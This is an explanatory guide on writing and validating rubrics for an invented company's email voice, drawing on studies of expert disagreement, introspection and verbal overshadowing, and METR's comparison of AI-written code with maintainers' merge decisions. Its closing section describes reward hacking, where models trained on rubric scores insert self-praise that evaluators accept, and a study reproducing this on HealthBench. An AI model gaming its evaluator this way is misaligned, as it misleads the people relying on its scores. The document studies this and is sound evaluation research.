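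Twelve of the 18 invented drafts announce planned maintenance, which the longest-serving editor regards as bad news and the newest doesn't. He asks the newest editor whether she would also reject the jokes if the rubric defined maintenance as bad news. She says she would, so a definition can settle the disagreement over these 12 drafts.

Another five drafts announce new features, and no criterion forbids jokes in those emails. The longest-serving editor would reject them anyway, because she thinks people reading email at work want only the facts. The newest editor thinks the jokes are why customers open these emails. No definition will settle this disagreement. The editors disagreed about the one remaining draft because the longest-serving editor had missed the joke.

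People's reasons are worth collecting even when their verdicts match. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people judged whether one statement followed from another and explained their answers. Those who disagreed were often answering different questions about the text. In about 13% of the data, people gave the same answer but understood the text differently. If one editor rejects a draft for its joke and another rejects it for its length, they will disagree once the writer cuts the joke.

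### How far professionals agree

Several tests of AI in professional work measure how well human experts agree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from HealthBench, in which 186 physicians judged whether AI answers met particular criteria. The physicians, who mostly worked in pairs, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, compared AI graders with physicians on 52 of the English cases.

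*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) covered law and finance and had two experts judge AI answers to 101 tasks. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covered finance, consulting, physics and chemistry. Two more annotators repeated the original annotators' work on 1,127 pairs of an answer and a criterion.

| Source | Measure | Professionals with one another | AI evaluators with professionals |
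|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas (HealthBench) | Macro F1 | 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme | 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| *JHealthBench-L* (English cases) | Macro F1 | 0.728 | 0.667 to 0.674 |
| Akyürek and colleagues (PRBench) | Cohen's kappa | 0.589 | 0.605 (GPT-4.1) |
| Wang and colleagues (ProfBench) | Fleiss' kappa | 0.912 | No kappa given |

Macro F1 gives equal weight to the criteria that an answer meets and those it misses. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters. An estimated kappa makes HealthBench comparable with the last two rows. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases and each passes 77%, the overall pass rate, kappa is about 0.36.

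The type of criterion probably explains much of the range from 0.36 to 0.91. A typical ProfBench criterion is that an answer states a particular point, such as that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments. Only 3.0% of the criteria concern style, and reviewers marked 41.4% as needing improvement at some stage. A house voice is nearly all style, so the invented company's editors will probably agree less than ProfBench's annotators did.

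Experts can agree that criteria are valid and still disagree about whether a particular answer meets them. In PRBench, experts had 93.9% agreement on the validity of one another's criteria, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.589 when they applied them.

In HealthBench, which physician gave the verdict accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, so not many physicians were consistently harsher or more lenient than the rest. Missing information had a larger effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. So before the invented editors argue about a draft, they should check that they have both seen the engineers' report on the outage.

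Information gaps, however, explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the rest came from individual physicians judging inconsistently.

### Choosing a response

The response to a disagreement should fit its cause. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this idea on two tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. It measured how ambiguous each item seemed to individual raters and, separately, how much the raters differed.

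Extra context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% and 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of items in the two tasks. Guidelines from group discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. But giving context for every item increased disagreement by 2.1% and 3.5%. A company can save its editors' time, and perhaps avoid new arguments, by discussing only the most ambiguous or disputed drafts.

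When people interpret a norm differently, it usually needs a clearer definition, which only the people who hold the norm can supply. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found the parts of a rubric on which AI judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them without seeing any human scores. The judges then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

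#### One person decides

Giving one editor the final word is quick and produces a consistent standard. It works best when the organization already accepts her authority. Critique shadowing depends on having one person decide. However, her mistakes and changes of mind become part of the norm, which also leaves out what her colleagues know.

The choice of person also affects how well an evaluator seems to work. Lin and colleagues asked a small open model to predict nine experts' scores without giving it any examples. It exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. An organization that picked its decider by how well a model predicted their scores would be choosing the person whose judgments were already closest to the model's.

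#### Discussion and Delphi rounds

When editors discuss a disagreement, one can learn something a colleague noticed, and the reason that persuades her can go into the rubric. But the most senior or most talkative person may win without persuading anyone.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s partly to avoid this. Each expert gives a verdict and reasons anonymously, a coordinator circulates a summary, and everyone votes again. The rounds continue until the verdicts stop changing. This takes much longer than a meeting, and people may move towards the average just to finish. With only three editors, each would also probably recognize the others' opinions despite the anonymity.

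#### Deliberation over cases

Editors may make more progress by discussing particular drafts than by discussing a rule in general. PolicyCraft supports this by showing a warning when the group's votes on a case conflict with the outcome under the current policy.

In one university course, for example, students drafted a rule about using AI to brainstorm project ideas. A student then added a case that the rule forbade but most of the group thought it should allow. The system flagged the conflict, another student revised the rule, and after further changes the rule won majority support.

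Kuo and colleagues compared PolicyCraft with a simpler version, which had no tools for working with cases, in two courses over three days. Students in each group wrote course policies on AI and then voted on them:

| | PolicyCraft | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| **First course: policies with majority support** | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| **Second course: policies with majority support** | 8 of 11 (73%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |

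A much higher percentage of the PolicyCraft group's proposals were well supported, but in the second course that group produced only one more well-supported policy than the other group. Much of the gap in that course came from the other group having more failed proposals. The full version of PolicyCraft also included AI assistants, so the cases may not explain all of the difference.

However, the PolicyCraft rules were longer. One instructor found that they captured important nuances but included similar policies that the students should have combined. Students from outside the courses didn't rate them significantly better than the rules from the simpler version. A rubric built this way would need an editor to merge overlapping criteria.

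#### Majority vote

Voting is easy and works well against inconsistency. If each of the three invented editors slips at random on about 4% of readings, two of them will slip on the same draft about 0.5% of the time. But a difference in values isn't random, so the same person is outvoted every time the issue comes up. A majority vote among the Thai examiners would have hidden one examiner's strict but coherent view of the missing citation.

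#### Separate rubrics

Sometimes two groups want different things for good reasons. For example, software developers may enjoy a joke that would irritate shop owners. A company could serve both by writing a separate rubric for each group.

Writing a separate rubric for each group makes most sense when the division is stable. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), disagreement came largely from lasting differences between annotators, and certain pairs consistently sided with or against each other. But each new rubric needs its own anchor examples and held-out set, and a customer who receives emails written under both rubrics will notice two voices.

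#### Keeping the spread of views

Some researchers, known as perspectivists, argue that a dataset should keep each person's verdict instead of merging them all into one label. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, turn this idea into a way of making decisions, which they tested on toxic comments:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment.
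2. The person using the system decides who should sit on the jury, for instance six women and six men.
3. The system repeatedly fills the seats with annotators who fit that description and predicts their ratings.
4. It combines the ratings into a verdict and shows how the jurors differed.

Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries in a test of the system, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The method works best when a decision affects some groups more than others, because it requires someone to state openly whose views count. But it needs many ratings from each annotator, and choosing the jury is itself a value judgment.

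The invented company could try a simple version, with one evaluator for each of its three editors. If all three evaluators predict the same verdict, the company follows it. Otherwise a person reads the draft, which gives the editors more to read.

Running several models on one rubric wouldn't have the same effect. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 26 models the same materials as the Thai examiners. Of these, 22 scored the three disputed answers in or near the majority's range, and none of the 26 reproduced the minority view. Each evaluator would probably need examples of one editor's verdicts.

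The invented company's three editors discuss the 12 maintenance drafts and agree to define planned maintenance as bad news. They vote two to one to allow jokes in announcements of new features, with the longest-serving editor against. Her objection comes from her values, not from a mistake, so the editors record it in the rubric, and the company will reconsider the question if customers complain.

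### Why a draft can pass every criterion and still fail

Voting causes a further problem when people vote on each criterion separately. Suppose that an email must be clear and warm to pass, and the three invented editors judge a draft as follows:

| | Clear? | Warm? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editor A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Editor B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Editor C** | No | Yes | No |
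| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Two of the three editors find the draft clear, and two find it warm, so a rubric that follows the majority on each criterion passes it. Yet two of the three would reasonably reject it, one for being unclear and the other for lacking warmth.

With three criteria, the rubric can even pass a draft that all three editors reject. This happens when each editor faults the draft on a different criterion, so every criterion still passes by two votes to one.

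Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that changing the voting rule can't remove it. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, gives every person the same weight and treats every statement in the same way. This result applies when the statements include two claims and their combination, such as "clear", "warm" and "clear and warm".

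An organization therefore has to choose between voting on the criteria and voting only on the overall verdict. Voting on the criteria lets it explain each verdict and apply the same reasons to later drafts, but it will sometimes pass work that most of its editors would reject. Voting only on the verdict follows the majority of editors but may leave the organization with no shared reason to give the writer.

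The problem can also distort a test of the evaluator. The invented company's held-out set records the majority's overall verdict, so an evaluator that judged both criteria exactly as the majority did would pass the draft in the table and be marked wrong. When the evaluator passes a draft that the majority failed, the rubric writer should check each editor's votes on the criteria before blaming the evaluator.

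Averaging people's scores can hide similar conflicts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) used people's scores on separate criteria to predict which of two answers they preferred overall. Predictions based on a person's own scores favored the answer that person liked less in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The rate rose to 28.8% when the predictions used the average of other people's scores instead.

### What an agreement score can mean

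Disagreement between people also limits how much anyone can learn from an evaluator's score. The two invented editors disagreed on 25 of the 100 drafts, and any verdict on one of those drafts matches exactly one editor. An evaluator's average agreement with the two editors therefore can't exceed 87.5% (75 + 12.5), which it reaches by matching both editors on all the other 75 drafts.

The disputed drafts add 12.5 points whatever the evaluator does. An evaluator that sides with the longest-serving editor on every disputed joke gets the same average as one that always sides with the newest, so the average doesn't show how an evaluator judges the drafts the editors disagree about.

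An evaluator can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being especially good. These editors agree with each other on 75% of drafts, but an evaluator that got five of the undisputed drafts wrong would still agree with them 82.5% of the time on average. In PRBench, GPT-4.1's kappa with the experts was slightly higher than the experts' kappa with each other, but that doesn't make it a better judge than they are.

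People can agree more with a settled verdict than with each other. For the Japanese cases in *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 with the final adjudicated labels. A grader that scored 0.80 against those labels would be above the physicians' agreement with each other, but below either physician's agreement with the labels.

An AI judge's low score is much easier to interpret when the human annotators nearly always agree. ProfBench's annotators nearly always agreed, yet its best AI judge scored only 78.2% on a measure that subtracts a penalty for favouring particular models' answers. Disagreement among the annotators explains little of that shortfall.

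Using the majority verdict of three or more people lets disputed cases count toward an evaluator's score, but it rewards the evaluator for siding with the majority. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing an AI judge by its agreement with a panel tends to select one that misses the minority's reading.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. It tests each of three physicians against the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician settles the cases where those two disagree. An AI grader is acceptable if it agrees with the three physicians' majority verdict about as well as the individual physicians agree with the verdicts they are tested against.

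The invented company can do the same with its three editors. It also reports the evaluator's agreement with the editors separately for drafts on which all three agree. For the other drafts, it lists which editors' judgments the evaluator matched.

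## How explaining a judgment can change it

The rubric writer at the invented company has asked the editors for reasons at almost every stage, including the interviews, the critiques of graded drafts and the dispute over jokes. Experts leave a lot out of such answers, and giving reasons can also change their preferences. The rubric would then record a judgment that an editor didn't hold until someone asked her to explain it.

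### Whether people know their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people typically have little insight into the mental processes behind their judgments. Newell and Shanks, in their 2014 critical review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, pick out two of their main claims. One is that people often name causes that had no effect on what they did and miss causes that did. The other is that people rarely explain their own behaviour any better than an observer could, because both rely on the same everyday theories about what causes what.

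In one of the experiments behind these claims, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right but gave its quality as the reason. When they were asked directly whether position had influenced them, they denied it.

Newell and Shanks reply that these people may have been right. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. She will end up with the pair on the right, but "quality" accurately describes how she chose. Position affects only the order in which she looks. They compare the experiment's conclusion to claiming that someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

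Later studies also found that people could predict or explain their own responses better than observers. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports this advantage in people's accounts of their own choices, though the observers were fairly accurate too. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. The wider dispute continues. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept many of Newell and Shanks's criticisms of method but say that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences.

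How someone asks also makes a difference. People's stated weights often differ from the weights inferred from their verdicts, but Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors did better when they only had to recognize their inferred weights. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of inferred weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they judged. Their picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The invented company could show an editor several draft rubrics and ask which comes closest to how she judges.

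### Jam, courses and posters

Even people who can report their reasons accurately may change their minds while doing so. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a book by Newell and Shanks, describes the experiment. The students tasted five jams that ranged in quality, according to trained experts. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote down why they had chosen their major. The rankings of the students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', compared with only 0.11 for the students who wrote about the jams.

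In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler proposed that analysing reasons can focus people's attention on poor criteria, which they then use to choose. They also proposed that evaluating many attributes can make people's judgments more moderate, so that they distinguish less between the options. Asking editors to score every criterion before giving an overall verdict is much the same as the second task, so it may also make their verdicts more moderate.

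Newell and Shanks object that the students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have confused one taste with another. In an early version of the experiment, five people explained each jam straight after tasting it, and their rankings were closer to the experts'. With so few people, this is only weak evidence.

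Another problem is that a student who disagrees with the experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) dealt with this by asking people later whether they were happy with their choice. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Everyone then rated the posters and chose one to take home.

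Of the 21 women who hadn't given reasons, 20 chose an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When a researcher telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Their written reasons suggest why. On average, they gave about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 and 0.92). For the art posters, the numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20), even though the other group strongly preferred the art. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated with her later ratings at 0.93 on average. A wish to look consistent probably explains less of this than it might have in the jam experiment, because the experimenter had said nobody would collect the reasons and then threw them in the trash.

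*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* offers a slightly different explanation. A poster only has to look good to the person choosing it, so their immediate reaction is a good guide, but deliberating makes people rely on that reaction less.

Either process could affect the invented editors. The "little nap" email is short and accurate, and it tells customers what they need to do. An editor who has to list reasons before giving her verdict could easily name those three merits, object only that the email is "a bit much", and approve a draft she would have rejected on sight.

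Wilson and colleagues expect examining one's reasons to do harm only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with one's first reaction. That is unlikely with a can opener, for example, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one. The loss of satisfaction was also concentrated among women who had taken few art courses, but the evidence for that difference is weak because one statistical test supported it and another didn't.

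### Describing a face

Describing something can also make it harder to recognize, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In experiments published in 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. In one experiment, those who described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup.

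Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this in laboratories around the world, following a plan that they had published in advance. By mistake, the plan put the description straight after the video instead of after a 20-minute puzzle. One laboratory noticed the error before anyone had analysed the data, so many of the teams ran a second study in the intended order:

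| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Fall in correct identifications | Fall in the matching 1990 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute puzzle, lineup | 31 | 4 points | 22 points |
| Video, 20-minute puzzle, description, lineup | 22 | 16 points | 25 points |

The effect is therefore real, but its size depends heavily on timing. Alogna and colleagues can't say exactly why, because the second study changed two intervals at once. People waited longer before describing the robber, and they went straight from describing him to the lineup.

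If the harm comes from judging immediately after describing, a 20-minute break should protect an editor's verdict. If it comes from waiting too long to describe, a break before the verdict won't help, and she should explain each draft soon after reading it. In either case, she can avoid the problem by giving her verdict before she explains anything.

Describing the robber may have made people more reluctant to pick anyone from the lineup, rather than damaging their memory. When people who had described him made a mistake, they were more likely than people who hadn't to say that he wasn't in the lineup, and less likely to pick the wrong man. The robber was in every lineup, so the experiment can't separate caution from poorer memory. Explaining her verdicts could likewise make an editor stricter, which would lower her pass rate but might not change how she ranks drafts. Or it could make her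 worse at telling good drafts from bad ones, which might not change her pass rate.

### Skill without the words for it

Verbal overshadowing doesn't affect everyone equally. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, asked 107 adults to taste a red wine, spend four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword, and then find it again among four wines. The participants fell into three groups:

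- The 39 novices rarely drank red wine. Describing it seemed to help them a little, though the difference wasn't quite significant.
- The 43 regular drinkers had little or no formal training. Without a description, they recognized the wine about as well as the experts did. Describing it made them significantly worse.
- The 25 experts were wine professionals or had taken several wine seminars. Describing the wine made almost no difference to them.

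Melcher and Schooler conclude that describing does harm when people's skill at perceiving exceeds their skill with words. The regular drinkers had learned to taste wine well but lacked the vocabulary to describe it, while the experts had both skills and the novices had neither. This explanation fits the results, but people chose how much wine to drink and whether to study it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

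An experiment with mushrooms avoided that problem by assigning people to different kinds of training. Some students spent about 40 minutes sorting mushroom photographs into types, learning only whether each answer was right. They then saw a new mushroom for ten seconds and had to find another photograph of the same kind among six. Those who described the mushroom before choosing were right 27% of the time, compared with 42% for those who didn't. Describing the mushroom did not significantly reduce accuracy among students with no training.

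Other students learned the names for the parts of a mushroom from a video lecture. At first this didn't clearly protect them. But in a second experiment, which pressed students harder to take notes, those who described the mushroom after the lecture were right 54% of the time, compared with 33% for those who didn't. The difference was only marginally significant, but if it is real, vocabulary helps most when people have worked at learning it.

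In the second experiment, strangers also tried to identify the mushrooms from the descriptions. They did equally well with descriptions from the sorting group and the lecture group, even though the sorting group had itself done much worse at recognizing the mushrooms. An editor's critique may likewise be clear and useful to a colleague even if writing it has made her own judgment worse.

Experts may not rely on words to remember a wine, so their vocabulary may protect them in some other way. Croijmans, Arshamian and colleagues (2020), in *Wine experts' recognition of wine odors is not verbally mediated*, found that experts remembered wine odors better than novices did, but that their memory was unrelated to how well they could name the wines. A task that interfered with silent naming didn't affect their memory either. The experts in the earlier study may therefore have relied on smell and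 taste throughout. Melcher and Schooler suggest that experts may be good at switching between words and perception, which would let them describe a wine and then go back to tasting it.

### How far this applies to editors and lawyers

None of these experiments tested editors or lawyers, for whom explaining a judgment should be less risky. An editor can reread a draft, whereas people in the experiments had to recognize the robber or the wine from memory. Drafts are also made of words, and Melcher and Schooler note that in the 1990 research, putting spoken statements into words slightly improved people's recognition of them. The risk should be small when an editor judges whether an email gives the right date, and greater when she judges its tone.

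Practice might help as well. Describing the wine did harm only in the first of two trials, and the mushroom experiments showed a similar pattern. Editors explain many drafts, so any harm might fade for them too. But Wilson and colleagues mention another study in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once.

For experts with the right knowledge, careful reasoning can improve a judgment. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which experienced doctors diagnosed complex cases 50% more accurately when they worked through them using a structured method than when they answered immediately. Novice doctors did worse after deliberating. In another study, 19 flight instructors explained in structured interviews how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, these explanations predicted their judgments better than weights inferred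 from their past decisions.

Lawyers are probably closer to the experienced doctors and the wine experts. They share a technical vocabulary, and a legal opinion usually has to give reasons that other lawyers can check. If a lawyer approves a contract but changes her mind while explaining why, her second verdict is probably the one to record, because a conclusion she can't justify doesn't meet her profession's standard.

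The invented editors are harder to classify. They explain their edits to writers every week, but in words such as "chummy" and "too eager", which meant different things to different people until the rubric writer began asking about them. In judging tone, they resemble the regular wine drinkers more than the experts. Customers also read an email quickly and don't analyse why it annoys them, so an editor's first reaction may be a better guide to theirs than a judgment the editor has explained.

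### Taking the verdict before the reasons

An organization doesn't have to settle these questions to protect itself. It can record each verdict before asking for any explanation, which costs almost nothing. At the invented company, the procedure is:

1. An editor reads each draft in a batch and marks it as pass or fail, without scoring any criteria.
2. She finishes the whole batch before explaining any of it. Describing one face can make people worse at recognizing other faces that they haven't described, according to research that Melcher and Schooler cite, so explaining one draft might affect her verdict on the next.
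3. She then explains the drafts that the rubric writer asks about, with each draft in front of her.
4. If she changes her mind, he records the new verdict beside the old one and asks what she noticed. He replaces the first verdict only if it was a slip.

The revision cycle already has editors grade a batch before they write critiques, and the possibility that explaining a judgment can change it is a good reason to keep the two steps apart. Critique shadowing collects grades and critiques together, which is quicker but leaves no record of what the expert thought before explaining.

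Unexplained verdicts are especially important in the held-out set. If the editors had explained what they thought of the 200 drafts before marking them, giving reasons might have changed some of the verdicts. Because the rubric comes from the same kind of reasons, the evaluator could then agree closely with the editors in the test and still pass emails that they would reject in their ordinary work. The editors marked these drafts before the interviews began, so the set doesn't have this problem. Any replacement set should also consist of drafts that nobody has discussed.

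When someone has the skill but no settled words for it, the rubric writer should treat her reasons as guesses to test against her verdicts. "Which line put you off?" is a safer first question than "Why did you reject it?", since Wilson and colleagues report that people who focus on their feelings without trying to explain them don't change their attitudes in the same way. Agreeing on what a word like "chummy" means, with examples, may also make later explanations safer, as the lecture on mushrooms seems to have done.

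The company can also measure whether explaining changes its own editors' verdicts. Each of the three editors regrades 60 old drafts blind. For 30 of them, chosen at random, she writes down her reasons before giving the new verdict. (These results are invented.)

| | Verdicts | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | 90 | 8 | 9% |
| **Reasons first** | 90 | 21 | 23% |

Ordinary inconsistency would account for about 8 of the 21 reversals in the second row, which leaves about 13 that probably came from the editors giving reasons. In 17 of the 21, an editor passed a draft she had originally rejected. The rubric writer reads those 17 explanations and finds that in most, the editor praises the draft for being clear and brief and hardly mentions its tone. He keeps the original rejections and adds a few of the drafts to the rubric as failing examples.

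## What written criteria leave out

All three editors at the invented company now approve of the rubric, but someone who applies every criterion correctly can still reach a different answer from theirs. The share of drafts on which this happens is the gap between the rubric and the norm. An evaluator's misreadings cause further disagreements.

### Faults that nobody listed

University teachers commonly tell students the grading criteria in advance. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes what can go wrong when teachers grade by those criteria. A teacher may think an essay is brilliant but find that it isn't outstanding on the listed criteria. Another essay may score well on every criterion and still seem mediocre. A teacher may also notice something important that isn't on the list. She can ignore it and give a grade she thinks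 is wrong, or count it and break her promise to grade by the listed criteria.

Sadler doubts that longer lists would solve this, because many criteria come to mind only when a piece of work breaks them. An invented outage email shows the difficulty: "Billing page failed 9:14. Resumed 9:54. Invoices sent in this period may be late. No action required." It contains no joke, doesn't tell customers how to feel, and describes how the outage affects their work, so it meets all three of the invented company's voice criteria. The editors still reject it because it reads like a server log. The rubric writer had asked them what "chummy" meant and which emails were warm, but the editors had never before rejected a draft this cold.

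However, a teacher who responds to something the criteria don't list may be acting on a prejudice. She may like an essay because the student who wrote it argued well in class, and a student with a lower grade could fairly complain. Sadler's brilliant essay is evidence against the criteria only if other teachers who don't know the student also find it brilliant.

Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies in *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007) and concluded that rubrics can make scores more reliable, especially if they are analytic, written for a specific task, and supported by examples or training. They did not conclude that a rubric by itself makes scores valid, or able to measure what matters. Scores can be reliable but not valid if graders all overlook the same quality.

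Comparative judgment uses no written criteria. Judges only choose the better of two pieces, and software ranks the pieces with the same kind of formula that infers weights from pairs of drafts. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019), Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues examined 49 assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Judges can evidently share a sense of quality without a written list, though they might also share a bias toward length or neat formatting.

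The method requires many decisions. Each comparison covers two drafts, so ranking 100 drafts with 12 comparisons per draft takes 600 decisions, and 30 per draft would take 1,500. It also doesn't give the writer reasons for a draft's rank. For the invented company, the method would make more sense as an occasional check on the rubric than as a replacement.

#### Code that passes its tests

Software provides a clearer measure of what explicit criteria miss. Automated tests check whether code does what they specify, while maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project's shared code. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has compared test results with maintainers' decisions.

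In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, such as hard-to-read code, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes on average.

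That study was small, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a better comparison. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models and addressed problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automated tests.

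Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Merge rates were about 35 percentage points below the test scores before this correction and about 24 points below after it. Even with the correction, roughly half the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

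The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. Only the complaints about code quality include much that resembles a house norm. Even some of the quality standards missing from the tests were explicit, since mature projects often write down their formatting rules and enforce them with software. Much of the difference between the tests' results and the maintainers' decisions therefore comes from criteria that someone could have added to the tests.

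The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, which usually means that models have seen its problems or solutions during training. That could raise test scores without making the code more acceptable to maintainers.

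### Skill that instructions don't convey

Criteria can also fail because the reader lacks the skill to use them. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written accounts alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though this contact didn't guarantee success.

One obstacle was that the laser wouldn't work if an electrical lead was too long. Early builders didn't know the length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right without noticing. Once somebody understood the problem, they could explain it in one sentence. This supports Collins's later view that much of what the builders lacked was relational and could be made explicit.

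Chick sexing is a more striking case. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks on their first day, and experts can sort about 1,000 an hour with more than 98% accuracy. People thought the skill took years of practice. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar used an expert's knowledge to write short instructions on where to look on the chick's underside and what shape to look for: a bulge meant a male, and a flat or hollow surface meant a female.

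Novices judged 18 photographs before and after reading it. Their accuracy rose from about 60%, only a little better than guessing, to about 84%, comparable to that of a sample of experts on the same pictures. The novices also began to find the same pictures difficult as the experts did. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the 18 pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

The photographs made the task easier in one respect. A professional has to hold a live chick, expose the right area and decide in less than half a second, and reading a page doesn't teach anyone to do that. An AI evaluator only has to judge what it is given, which is the skill the instruction taught well.

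The study gives a reason not to assume that a skill can't be put into words just because experts learned it slowly. It gives less reason to think that a house voice can be. A chick's sex can be checked, and a single visible feature settles most cases. The invented company has one rule that works almost as well, about asking customers for praise. Its editors rejected 14 of the 15 drafts that broke it. But most rejected drafts don't break that rule, and the rest may not share such a simple feature.

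### When experts use the firm's documents

Using written knowledge doesn't necessarily help. In *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* (2005), Martine Haas and Morten Hansen studied 182 teams at a management consulting company that were bidding for work. The teams could use the firm's electronic documents, such as material from earlier projects, and ask colleagues for advice.

Highly experienced teams were more likely than inexperienced ones to lose a bid if they used the firm's documents. Teams that particularly needed to stand out from competitors were also less likely to win if they used them. This is plausibly because experts spend time on documents that teach them little, while borrowed material makes a bid look like everyone else's. In some other situations, using the firm's knowledge helped.

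Haas and Hansen's later paper, *Different Knowledge, Different Benefits* (2007), found that documents saved teams time but didn't improve the quality of their work, while personal advice improved quality but didn't save time.

Teams in the study chose whether to use documents, so those with difficult bids may have searched harder for help. The documents were also materials to reuse, not criteria for judging. The findings are most relevant if the invented company gives its rubric to writers as a guide. The rubric would probably help new writers with routine outage emails, where sounding alike does no harm. An experienced writer working on an important announcement might do better to talk to an editor.

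### Aiming at the rubric

A rubric can work well on drafts by people who have never seen it and badly once someone starts writing to satisfy it. The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, the model tends to do what researchers call reward hacking, which means producing whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

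Huang and colleagues reported an early example in 2025, which Rezaei and colleagues also describe. Models trained on rubric scores began to include praise for their own answers, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the evaluator often treated that praise as accurate.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the problem by adding a bonus for self-praise to the evaluator's scores. On HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, their small model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with ordinary scores, and 36.1 after training with the bonus included.

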